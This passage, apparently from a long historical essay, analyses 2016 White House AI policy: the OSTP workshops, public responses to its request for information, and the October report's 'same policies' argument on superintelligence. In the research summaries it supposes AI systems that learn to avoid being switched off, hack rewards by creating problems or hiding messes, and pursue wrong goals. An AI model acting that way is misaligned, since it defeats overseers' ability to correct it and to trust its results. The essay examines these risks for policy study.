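The attendee cared about the control problem and concentrated the notes on it, warning at the start that this selection makes superintelligence seem to have come up more often than it did. If anything, the bias would lead readers to overestimate how much attention the subject received, so it does not favor the claim that participants dismissed it.

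The evidence about people's private views is weaker. Between 70 and 100 people were watching at any given time, but the attendee talked to about twelve from outside organisations concerned with existential risk. According to the notes, none of the sceptics seemed familiar with research on the control problem. In a later exchange with readers, the attendee admitted not having asked any of them about it directly, and added that some people who knew the research and found it reasonable might have kept quiet. Matheny, for example, had worked at Bostrom's institute. The notes show that most participants did not want to discuss long-term risk at this meeting, but not how many had studied the arguments and rejected them.

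Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) matches the notes on who spoke and in what order. It also shows that Horvitz, Mallah and Amodei spoke on 27 June, the university's own day, and that none of them was among the 17 speakers at the public workshop. Microsoft's entry for Horvitz's talk, *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same venue. The talks that dealt most openly with superintelligence were therefore not part of the event the White House co-hosted, although Felten was also on the 27 June programme. A summary attached to what appears to be the recording of Amodei's talk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes him as emphasising near-term, empirical problems over speculation about the far future.

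Conn's account of the whole series supports the attendee's general impression. Conn, who watched four of the workshops, said in *Transcript* (2016), an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, that researchers were often "very adamant" that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Conn and the attendee both took long-term risk seriously and may have been quick to notice when others did not. But their account fits the programme, in which no workshop had general AI as its main theme.

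The attendee suspected that press coverage of Musk and Hawking had made researchers less willing to consider the subject. The guess is plausible, given how much several speakers feared bad publicity.

### New York and the case for more AI

The organisers of the last workshop, on 7 July, limited it to the near term, which they took to mean the next five to ten years. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the audience that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of AI". He said in *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016) that the first three reactions to almost any innovation should be to cheer it.

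His reason was productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Its growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies, and in the United States it had fallen from 2.3 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 to 1.1 percent over the following decade. Without faster productivity growth, wages rise slowly and the government finds it harder to pay its long-term bills. Robots had added an estimated 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, but AI was still too new to have had much effect on the economy as a whole.

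Furman worried about who would gain from AI. Using well-known estimates of which occupations were threatened by automation, his council estimated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. He thought AI might continue the trends of recent decades, in which technology had contributed to inequality and to a fall in the share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work. He favored education, training and help with finding jobs, and opposed replacing the existing welfare system with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

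Furman, an economic adviser in the White House, wanted AI policy to speed up progress and spread the gains more widely. He was not replying to Bostrom, and he mentioned general intelligence only as something in which people still had a substantial advantage over machines. People with other concerns about AI had until 22 July to answer the request for information that Felten had announced in Pittsburgh.

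## June to September 2016: what the public told the White House

OSTP published its request for information (RFI) on 27 June 2016, the day Carnegie Mellon held its technical workshop in Pittsburgh. Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or post until 22 July. Felten wrote that the office wanted to know "how America can best prepare for the future of AI", according to FedScoop's *White House seeks public input on artificial intelligence*.

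### What OSTP asked

OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists eleven topics. The first four, which include safety and control, match the themes of the four workshops that OSTP had originally announced. The next five concern research and the people who do it, including which questions are most pressing and how universities can keep their AI teachers. The tenth is about prizes and similar incentives, and the last is for anything else people want to raise.

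The safety topic reads, in full, "the safety and control issues for AI". OSTP did not explain what it meant by control, and the notice does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The full set of replies, in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shows that respondents interpreted the topic very differently. Stefano Albrecht of the University of Texas wrote about software agents that interfere with one another. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote about possible human extinction. Because OSTP did not ask about superintelligence, a reply that omits it is weak evidence that the writer had considered the danger and dismissed it.

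### Who answered

OSTP received 161 responses and released them on 6 September as a document and a machine-readable data file. Felten and Lyons said the responses came from individuals, academics, non-profits and industry. There were slightly fewer respondents than responses, because one man sent his answer in three parts and a student sent the same text twice.

OSTP published the replies as received. One reads in full "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. A truck driver warned that automation would take his job, and a theological student or teacher in Budapest proposed giving robots ancestral voices using the Kabbalah and Verdi. Christopher Brouns, who described himself as a citizen, asked officials to imagine a machine that understood people could turn it off and did not want them to. This is close to Bostrom's argument about self-preservation,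 although Brouns thought the trouble would begin when robots became self-aware.

There appears to be no published count of the responses that mention general AI or superintelligence. On a generous reading, about ten of the first 27 in OSTP's file refer to AI that matches or surpasses people, or to machines taking over. Some of these are jokes or references to *Terminator*. The proportion may not hold for the whole file, because it opens with many short notes from private individuals.

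The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the best-known selection of responses on the subject, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which reprints parts of 14 of them. MIRI was an interested party, and two of the 14 were its own. It warned readers that its cuts had removed important context.

MIRI does not seem to have quoted only its allies, since it left out Yampolskiy, who had written at length about dangerous AI, and included people who thought such worries belonged in science fiction. Its excerpts are good evidence of which arguments the White House received, but they can't show how common each was.

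### The case for long-term research

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, meaning ones that researchers could start work on immediately.

The first was scalable oversight, the problem of the cleaning robot that could not ask its owners about every object. The same problem arises if a program drafts replies to patients and a doctor reads every draft in the first week but only one in a thousand a year later. The program should write the unread drafts as carefully as the ones the doctor reads.

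Interruptibility means that a system has no incentive to resist when people stop it. A warehouse robot scored on how many boxes it moves will score lower whenever an engineer switches it off, so if it learns from experience, it may learn to keep away from the engineer. The institute wanted algorithms that would not learn to avoid interruption, so that people could halt even a highly capable system in an emergency. It cited its recent work with DeepMind.

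The institute's example of reward hacking was a system that causes problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them.

Value learning means working out what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational. A man trying to quit smoking may still buy cigarettes, and a shopping assistant that treated every purchase as proof of what he wanted would keep ordering more. The institute thought progress on value learning would also ease some of the other problems, because many of them arise when programmers try to write down a precise objective and get it wrong.

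*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also covered scalable oversight and reward hacking. Its five problems did not include interruptibility, which deals most directly with the disputed last step of the basic worry, in which a system works against the people trying to correct it. The institute's list partly answered Amodei's view that it was too early to work on the long-term concerns directly, because researchers could study all four topics with existing algorithms, though a solution that works on a warehouse robot might not work on a superintelligence.

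In his response to the White House, MIRI's Andrew Critch wrote that machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers found it faster to build something and see what happened than to predict the result from theory. He considered this approach useful in 2016 but a bad one for a superintelligent machine. He wanted a theory that people could use to reason about such a machine before running it, even in a test. He also thought machine learning researchers should learn from computer security, where teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

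Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the basic worry that a system might pursue the wrong goals "all too well", which he said had little to do with films about conscious machines that rebel. He thought researchers in machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of agents could together find much stronger guarantees about how advanced systems would behave.

The Future of Life Institute argued for public funding on economic grounds. It said that AI research led to valuable products, which paid for more research, but that work on safety and ethics could be left short of money because companies had less reason to fund it. The institute listed 18 research topics it wanted funded, several of them from MIRI's agenda. Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, also argued for public funding, but more briefly. He wrote that over the "very long term" AI systems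 would need to learn what their users want without specific rules, and that public money could help researchers start on this early instead of reacting after something went seriously wrong.

In his response to OSTP, Yampolskiy estimated that about 10,000 scientists were working to make machines more capable and about 100 were working full-time on controlling them. He gave no source for either figure. He also worried more than the institutes did about people who would build dangerous AI deliberately, including doomsday cults, governments, and unethical AI safety researchers who wanted to justify their funding.

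Some people outside the institutes that studied AI risk also took general AI seriously. According to MIRI's excerpts, Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that narrow AI had obvious benefits but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He also feared that the rich and powerful would one day copy their brains into software and so multiply their influence. He thought this might do more harm than a superintelligence, because such people's intelligence is "limited, biased, and self-serving".

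Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, reminded OSTP that the mathematician I. J. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of a machine more intelligent than any person. Good put it at a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes, but admitted he didn't know whether the number should be positive or negative.

These were mostly requests for money, which would have had to come from agencies with research budgets, such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA.

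### Google and X

Google and X, its former research division, wanted practical engineering research. Alex Kozak of X wrote that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Google employees had helped write, described "the right technical challenges" for people who wanted to build better and safer products. Andrew Kim of Google said that no system is perfect and that rigorous engineering could give developers the tools to deal with errors. He also praised research on bias and discrimination, which he called short-term questions.

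Neither company mentions superintelligence in the passages MIRI chose. But the Future of Life Institute endorsed the same paper, and Bostrom's institute wanted work on two of its five problems. An agency could therefore have funded research on reward hacking, for example, without taking a position on whether a superintelligence would ever exist.

### The AI societies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) said research to make AI safer was urgent. It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering that would draw on older branches of engineering. It was particularly concerned about the speed and scale of automated decisions, since machines can act much faster and more widely than people can monitor. Financial firms had already competed to trade as quickly as possible, and the AAAI suggested that the government consider whether to limit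 the speed of automated decisions in some settings.

The association also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build moral values into machines. But it said most AI researchers were sceptical about the superintelligence in Bostrom's book, and successes such as AlphaGo's had led the public to think AI systems were more general than they were. It did not want "false perceptions of threat" to hold back research.

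The AAAI and Bostrom differed most over the association's passing remark that losing control of an AI system is "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. If that is right, the methods that keep aircraft and power stations safe should largely be enough for AI. Bostrom thought that a sufficiently capable system, unlike a failing power station, would anticipate its operators' attempts to correct it. The AAAI's claim described the systems of 2016 well, but the excerpt contains no argument that it would hold for general AI.

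The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI (ACM SIGAI) wrote mainly about what the public believed about AI. It complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and science fiction, and said most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. It considered exaggerated hopes harmful too, because people who expect too much of AI may use it carelessly, and their disappointment may cause a backlash against research. Its excerpt, unlike the AAAI's, does not ask for safety research.

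Mark Finlayson, an AI researcher at Florida International University, was harsher, telling OSTP that Musk and Hawking "know nothing about AI". But he argued that if machines replaced workers completely, the profits of whole industries could go to a single company or person, and free societies might not survive it. He wanted the government to pay social scientists to study the problem because he thought the leaders of AI research were dangerously ignorant of history.

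### Warnings against alarm

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become conscious and acquire a will of their own. It said that AI was a technology people designed, and that officials should worry about people who misused it or made mistakes with it. This is a reasonable reply to Brouns, but it does not answer Soares, who had also rejected the story about conscious machines and worried that people would make a mistake when they set a goal.

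The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that nobody could measure the danger of a runaway AI, so officials should not talk as if the risk were known. Ryan Hagemann, who wrote its response, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". His advice on how officials should talk is reasonable, but a risk that nobody can measure could still be large. Hagemann also argued that private organisations were already dealing with the long-term questions. He gave OpenAI as his example, although Goodfellow, writing from OpenAI, had asked for public funding.

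The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton also set aside what it called "clichés of robot rebellions" and discussed software that wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend. But it warned OSTP that systems may teach themselves bad behaviour if it helps them reach "an overly focused goal", which was roughly the institutes' concern.

### Regulation, and what the October report used

MIRI advised the government against "broad regulatory interventions". Soares reasoned that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI, and that the technology could soon save lives and solve social problems. He preferred incentives for companies and countries to work together, which he hoped would discourage them from racing one another. MIRI, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, largely agreed on regulation with Engine, which spoke for start-ups and told OSTP that existing laws were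 adequate.

Some individuals wanted stricter rules. William Branch, who worked for the contractor Leidos but was writing for himself, said the law should guarantee that people can turn off autonomous software, and that an independent laboratory should test it first. Another respondent wanted criminal penalties for some uses of AI, and a third wanted Congress or the government to put the technology in the public domain.

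In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council described a "general consensus" among the commenters that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable at that time. It said they wanted agencies to adapt existing rules where necessary, as with vehicle safety rules and self-driving cars. It cited a blog post by Felten and Lyons for this and gave no figures. The claim fits most of the organisations whose responses appear above, though the AAAI's suggestion about limiting automated decisions fits it a little less well.

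The council also wrote that many commenters had discussed the lack of diversity among people who work in AI, which they thought made biased systems more likely. In a note about autonomous weapons, it named DeepMind and Human Rights Watch as two of the respondents who had raised that issue. Its passages on general AI and on safety cite the workshops and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but none of the 161 responses, so the citations don't show whether the four topics from Bostrom's institute influenced what the council wrote.

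## October 2016: the White House report on general AI

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, five months after OSTP promised it. The AI subcommittee wrote the report, and its parent group, the Committee on Technology, reviewed and agreed with the contents. Most of the 39 pages of main text deal with narrow AI: its uses for the public and for government agencies, the rules for self-driving cars and drones, and its effects on jobs, fairness and weapons.

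The report devotes very little space to general AI. The council defined it, described the fears about it and gave a verdict in five paragraphs, about 450 words. It returned to the subject in a passage of less than two pages on forecasting and in a few remarks elsewhere, including one that leading researchers saw "no clear path" to general AI. The term does not appear in the executive summary, the conclusion or any of the 23 recommendations. The summary covers drones, computer science lessons and low-wage jobs, but not the council's position on superintelligence.

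### The same-policies argument

The Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Put in order, its argument runs like this:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
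3. The fears should therefore have little effect on what the government does now.

The committee thought the policies were the same because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address milder, existing ones, such as risks to security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. It also wanted people who build or use AI to consider long-term social and ethical questions as the technology matured. It said "some attention" to harmful superintelligence was prudent, but that such concerns should not be the main basis for AI policy.

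The claim about dates cannot support the conclusion by itself. If a city expects a flood in 2050 and a sea wall takes thirty years to build, the city has to start by 2020. Oren Etzioni, who had opened the Seattle workshop, argued in a 2016 article that superhuman AI did not threaten humanity's existence because surveyed experts did not expect it soon. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a reply by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superintelligence was imminent.

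So the committee's conclusion depends mostly on the claim about policies. That claim is more plausible than it may look, because small failures and large ones can have the same cause. The council borrowed an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt, in which a program learns to tell real names from false ones. The program may learn that a unique first name suggests a false name. This works for the population as a whole, but it also leads the program to reject real people from a small ethnic group whose names are rare in the data, which the developers did not intend. Better tests, or ways to see what a program has learned, would help them find this mistake, and might one day help someone find a dangerous goal in a much more capable system.

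The committee did not list the policies it would have wanted if the fears were justified, so readers could not compare them with the policies it recommended.

### When one policy suits both cases

If the same-policies claim was true, officials did not have to decide whether Bostrom was right, because they would do the same thing either way. That was probably convenient for a subcommittee with twenty departments and agencies on it.

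The claim is false if some affordable measure is worth taking only when the fears are justified. Officials then have to ask how likely the fears are to be right. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the difference. Each measure costs $20 million, and the table gives its benefit minus that cost.

| Measure | If the fears are justified | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Securing hospital computers | +$100 million | +$80 million |
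| Research on the control problem | +$4,980 million | −$10 million |

The committee had in mind measures like securing the hospital computers, which is worthwhile in both cases, so officials can do it without having an opinion on superintelligence.

The research costs $20 million. If the fears are groundless, it produces $10 million worth of useful by-products, for a net loss of $10 million. If they are justified, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough to be worth $5 billion, for a net gain of $4,980 million. An official who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the fears are justified should expect the research to be worth about $40 million more than it costs (1 percent of $4,980 million minus 99 percent of $10 million). It pays for itself as long as the chance is above roughly 1 in 500.

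The official in this example should still fund the research despite being 99 percent sure that the fears are wrong. The committee therefore needed a stronger claim than "probably not justified." It needed to show either that there were no measures like the research, or that the fears were so unlikely that even cheap precautions were a waste.

A defender of the committee would object that the $5 billion should include only what the government gains by starting now instead of later. If researchers who began in 2030 would get just as far before general AI arrived, starting in 2016 would gain almost nothing, and general AI being far off would be a good reason to wait. Andrew Ng made a similar point with his remark about overpopulation on Mars. But if Bostrom was right that the control problem might take decades to solve, an early start would be very valuable. Prunkl and Whittlestone took much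 the same view of the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom. They thought it was less about when general AI would arrive than about how important and tractable it was to work on the risks already.

The committee had partly protected itself by including research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges among the policies that suited both cases. But someone certain that superintelligence would never exist would have little reason to pay for research on managing it. Including that research makes most sense as insurance in case the fears are right, so the fears had already affected policy a little. The committee conceded this by writing "almost" and "some attention", but left open how much the fears should affect policy. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so the imaginary $20 million programme would have taken less than 2 percent of that.

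The council's enthusiasm for faster progress is harder to fit into the argument. It reported that AI researchers could absorb a significant increase in funding, and that this would speed up progress. Faster progress would be nearly all beneficial if the fears are groundless, but if they are justified, it may leave less time to solve the control problem before general AI arrives. Someone who shared the fears might still want the extra money, perhaps for safety research or to keep the United States ahead of other countries, but would want more control over how agencies spent it.

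The committee's claim that policies should be "almost exactly the same" with or without the fears was more defensible for regulation. Even MIRI had advised OSTP against broad regulation, and Bostrom's institute had recommended research topics. In 2016, a worried government's policies might therefore have differed fairly little from an unworried one's, mainly in the research budget. That supports the committee's claim better than anything in its own report does, but it also means that the fears should have affected research funding.

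### Whether near-term and long-term concerns call for the same work

Six days before the council published its report, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2016) made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that nobody had to choose between long-term and short-term threats from AI, because some actions dealt with both.

He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018), where he divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on the radical possibilities. He argued that if an activity serves both purposes, the two sides can stop debating and do it. He proposed persuading more AI researchers to care about their work's effects on society, doing technical research on how to make any AI more beneficial, and adopting policies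 that improve the effects of all AI. He thought emphasising near-term AI would often be better in practice, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it.

Baum's argument resembles the committee's but claims less. Baum held that some activities serve both sides, whereas the committee's argument requires that nearly all the right policies do. Finding some policies that serve both sides does not show that no others are worthwhile. Baum's account of the futurists explains why they would expect many worthwhile policies outside that overlap. Many of them give future lives the same weight as present ones, so a transformative AI matters to them even if it is improbable and centuries away. They weigh it against risks such as nuclear war and global warming. Baum acknowledged that this view can look harsh, since it may treat racial bias in criminal sentencing, which harms people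 today, as less important than a machine that nobody has built.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They wrote that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This partly supports the committee's position, because it implies that work on today's problems can help with tomorrow's. But if current policies shape the long term, officials choosing between two ways of regulating self-driving cars, for example, have a reason to ask which would leave them better prepared for more capable systems. Long-term concerns would then influence current policy even when officials put the near-term problem first.

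Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the division itself, and used the White House report as an example of how people equate "long-term" with general AI. They separated four questions that the phrase combines: how advanced the AI is, and how far off, how certain and how extreme its effects are. The answers can vary independently. An unfair program that exists today might do lasting damage to equality, and a system well short of general AI might cause serious harm within ten years. The committee's argument covers only two cases, the ordinary risks already visible and a superintelligence decades away. Policies that suit both may still fail to address risks in between.

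They also noted that people who prioritised advanced AI disagreed substantially about which risks mattered most and what to do about them. Because there was no agreed programme for a government that took the fears seriously, it is still difficult to check the claim that the government should adopt nearly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified.

Later writers mostly kept to the more modest version. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had written to OSTP in 2016, argued against a new group of commentators who wanted to set existential risk aside in favour of immediate harms. He asked why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections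 between them. He accepted that money and attention are limited, but thought this was a reason to tackle the two together, since separate specialists may waste effort. His complaint applies less to the committee, which had at least asked for some long-term research.

### Four statements about dates

The report contains four statements about timing that are not very consistent with each other. One is the council's claim that general AI was at least decades away.

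| Where it appears | What it says |
|---|---|
| Covering letter from John Holdren and Megan Smith | Machines are "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years |
| Main text | General AI will not arrive "for at least decades" |
| Note to the main text | Experts' dates range from 2030 to centuries away |
| Section on forecasting | In a survey of AI researchers, half gave general AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 |

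The council attributed the estimate of "at least decades" to a consensus among private-sector experts, but the note attached to that sentence cites no survey or study that found one. It gives the range that starts in 2030, only 14 years after the report. Not all experts shared the council's view, but most may have, and a consensus doesn't require everyone to agree.

The survey is compatible with "at least decades" if that can mean slightly more than two decades, but it is much harder to reconcile with the letter, which called arrival by 2036 very unlikely. A researcher who gave general AI an even chance of arriving in the 24 years to 2040, with the same chance in each year that it had not yet arrived, would have put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at about 44 percent. To agree with the letter and put that chance at, say, 5 percent, the researcher would have to assign the other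 45 percentage points to the last four years. Some respondents may have believed that, but probably not half of them.

The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It had reason to discount them, because AI researchers had often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

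That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it doesn't show that a later date is safe to assume. The statement in the letter is a 20-year forecast, the kind that the council had called rarely better than a coin flip. The letter applied doubts about forecasting more strictly to early dates than to its own. It would have been closer to the evidence to say that general AI was probably decades away, but that many of the researchers who had answered a survey saw a substantial chance of it by 2040. The same-policies argument could still have held, although starting research early would have looked more urgent.

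### Signs that general AI is getting closer

At the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers how the government would recognise milestones, especially ones suggesting that general AI was approaching. The council sorted the answers into three kinds.

Some researchers expected narrow AI to broaden gradually until one system could do a wide range of loosely defined jobs. Their example of a milestone was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. This is hard for a robot because it involves handling objects it has never seen and judging what to throw away.

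Others thought general AI would come from gradually combining the separate techniques of narrow AI. A milestone would be a single method that handled applications that had previously needed several methods.

The remaining group thought progress would come from solving particular technical problems. They most often mentioned transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned in one task to help it learn another. For instance, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

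These milestones are sensible ones to watch, and an official could do so without accepting any theory about superintelligence. But researchers disagreed about the route to general AI, so a milestone on one route would not necessarily mean much to those who expected another. The household robot milestone tests mechanical hands as well as intelligence, so a system could be very capable at desk work even if no robot could yet make a bed.

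The council did not say how close to general AI any milestone would be, or what the government should do when one was reached. This is a gap in its larger argument, because its case for waiting depends on watching for milestones. If the control problem takes 15 years to solve and a milestone comes five years before general AI, the warning will come ten years too late. Nobody knew either number in 2016, and the council did not discuss them.

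Officials also needed to know when milestones were reached. The council noted that academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research in AI, and that the companies regularly announced and published their results. It warned that if competition made the companies more secretive, monitoring might become more difficult and public concern might increase. Secrecy would make IARPA's searches of papers and patents less effective. It would also weaken the surveys and prediction markets the council suggested, because participants might not know about unpublished research.

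### The recommendations on monitoring, research and safety

Five of the 23 recommendations have a fairly close connection to advanced AI risk, although none mentions it.

Under Recommendation 10, the AI subcommittee was to monitor developments and report regularly to senior officials, "especially with regard to milestones". It was also to revise its list of milestones as experts changed their minds, and to consider reporting to the public. This was the most definite of the five recommendations because it gave a specific job to an existing group. Recommendation 11 extended the monitoring to other countries, but assigned it only to "the Government".

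Recommendation 12 asked companies to keep the government informed about their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach milestones soon. This was the council's response to the danger of secrecy, and compliance was voluntary. A company that stopped publishing to protect its lead over competitors would also have reason to be careful about what it told officials. The council did not propose a legal duty to report, which would have needed authority from Congress.

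Recommendation 13 called on the government to prioritize "basic and long-term AI research". The council used "long-term" to mean research that takes many years to produce benefits. Companies invest too little in such work because other people get much of the benefit, and the council cited estimates that total research spending was between a quarter and half of the level that would be best for economic growth. The Future of Life Institute had used similar reasoning to ask for public money for safety research. But Recommendation 13 does not mention safety, and an agency could have followed it fully by funding only work on more capable systems.

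The committee's advice to study the challenges of longer-term capabilities therefore appeared only in the body of the report, not as a recommendation, and no agency was named to carry it out. The companion plan for federal research, published the same day, covered safety research in more detail.

In Recommendation 19, the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to continue working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It explained that engineering disciplines usually begin as a craft practised by talented amateurs using intuition. They then become commercial, with skilled practitioners who use rules of thumb, and finally develop rigorous methods and well-established theory. Machine learning was still as much art as science, and the council thought its practitioners could learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants.

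In its response to OSTP, the AAAI had asked for the same discipline and wanted the government to fund it. The recommendation included the discipline but no funding, and it assigned no tasks to federal agencies.

The section that leads up to Recommendation 19 contains a much stricter principle. The council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if the people responsible cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. Applied to general AI, this principle would have required solving the control problem before release. But the council was writing about things like robots and cars, and it did not turn the principle into a recommendation.

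It also reprinted the list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and summed them up as the question of how to give intelligent machines common sense. That describes a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical socket because it doesn't know any better, but it is a poor description of reward hacking. A robot that covers up a mess to improve its score may fully understand what its owners would think, and knowing more about people could make it better at hiding things. The summary left out reward hacking, the problem in the paper closest to the fears the council had set aside 25 pages earlier.

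### First reactions

MIRI called the report "very promising". It was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and, as MIRI put it, recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It also noted that the council had discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper reviewing past AI predictions.

MIRI reprinted the committee's conclusion that the fears should have little impact on policy and did not dispute it. MIRI may have read the report generously, since the research it praised appears in the text but not among the 23 recommendations. Still, its approval was consistent with its advice to OSTP. A paragraph in a White House report was also a kind of recognition for a small organisation whose subject many AI researchers thought belonged in science fiction.

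The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, approved of the report for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote the review in November 2016 for the journal *AI and Society*. He recommended the report as balanced and comprehensive and said that it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", his term for machines overtaking people and replacing them as the dominant species. He repeated the committee's argument that the immediate actions should be the same whether or not the concerns were justified, but did not test it. "Ignores" is not quite right, because the committee had considered the concerns before setting them aside.

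*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2016), a paper dated June 2016, four months before the White House report, argued that the danger came from machines that were too dumb. Bundy thought such machines could harm individuals but not humanity, and that worrying about clever machines distracted people from the dumb ones. His review of the report called narrow systems "idiot savants" and found no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

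He was less satisfied with how the council had handled the issues he did care about. A doctor cannot responsibly accept a program's diagnosis without some explanation, he wrote, and the council had recognised this problem but had not discussed how to solve it. It had said nothing about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collected, and it had left the hard questions about jobs and autonomous weapons for later. He also thought there could be no sensible debate about the dangers of the Singularity unless the public understood that a program that plays Go brilliantly cannot drive a car.

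Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, thought the council had badly underestimated AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He compared it instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

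Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. This is a reason to think general AI is possible, but it doesn't help to predict the date, which the council had emphasised. He was also a little unfair about the comparison with mobile computing, which comes from a passage on the near-term benefits of AI.

He expected economic and social harms that had little to do with the *Terminator* films. Machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. Children who learned to speak by talking with machines would be easy to manipulate. And if wealth came to depend on intelligence, and intelligence on how large an artificial brain a person could afford, a few very intelligent minds would far surpass everyone else and exclude ordinary people from the most important decisions.

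Hibbard therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. The council's recommendations on transparency were much narrower, and mainly concerned open data and systems that state and local governments bought with federal grants. Hibbard answered the objection that disclosure would teach criminals how to build dangerous AI by saying that respectable companies hide things too, as Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. He also wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems around the world, as it already searched for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such a programme would be expensive and intrusive, and would make sense only if AI may become roughly as powerful as Hibbard expected, so officials could not assess it without first deciding how seriously to take the fears about advanced AI.

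## October 2016: the federal research plan and long-term safety

The White House report's companion document, a plan for federal AI research, dealt with advanced AI risk more directly. On 15 June 2016 the AI subcommittee asked the NSTC's subcommittee for networking and information technology research and development (NITRD) to produce the plan. NITRD formed a task force, which finished it in about four months.

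Lynne Parker, who ran the National Science Foundation's division for intelligent systems, led the task force with Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA. Most of the other members came from agencies that conduct or fund research, such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and DARPA. The AI subcommittee was broader and included the Social Security Administration and the Department of Labor.

### Seven strategies and no budget

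The AI subcommittee wanted priorities for federal research money, especially in areas where companies were unlikely to invest. The National Science and Technology Council published seven "strategies", which in plain terms were to:

1. pay for long-term AI research, which might take ten years or more to produce results
2. find better ways for people and AI systems to work together
3. study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI
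4. make AI systems safe and secure
5. share data and test environments
6. develop standards and benchmarks
7. find out how many AI researchers the country needed

The numbers do not rank the strategies, although the task force called long-term research one of the most important federal priorities.

None of the strategies came with money. In the covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's plan, NITRD's co-chairs, Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, wrote that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies. Each agency would keep to its own mission and budget, while coordinating with the others so that federal research as a whole fitted the plan. The National Science Foundation and DARPA could therefore each leave the same topic to the other without breaking any rule.

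The task force recommended that agencies work out a framework for coordinating their AI research and that they study the supply of researchers. It said the framework might require new funding programmes, but it did not propose any or suggest an amount.

The government spent about $1.1 billion in 2015, and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016, on unclassified research into "AI-related technologies", a loose category. The task force did not divide the 2015 total among its seven strategies, so it gave no baseline for measuring later spending on safety research.

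### Research towards general AI

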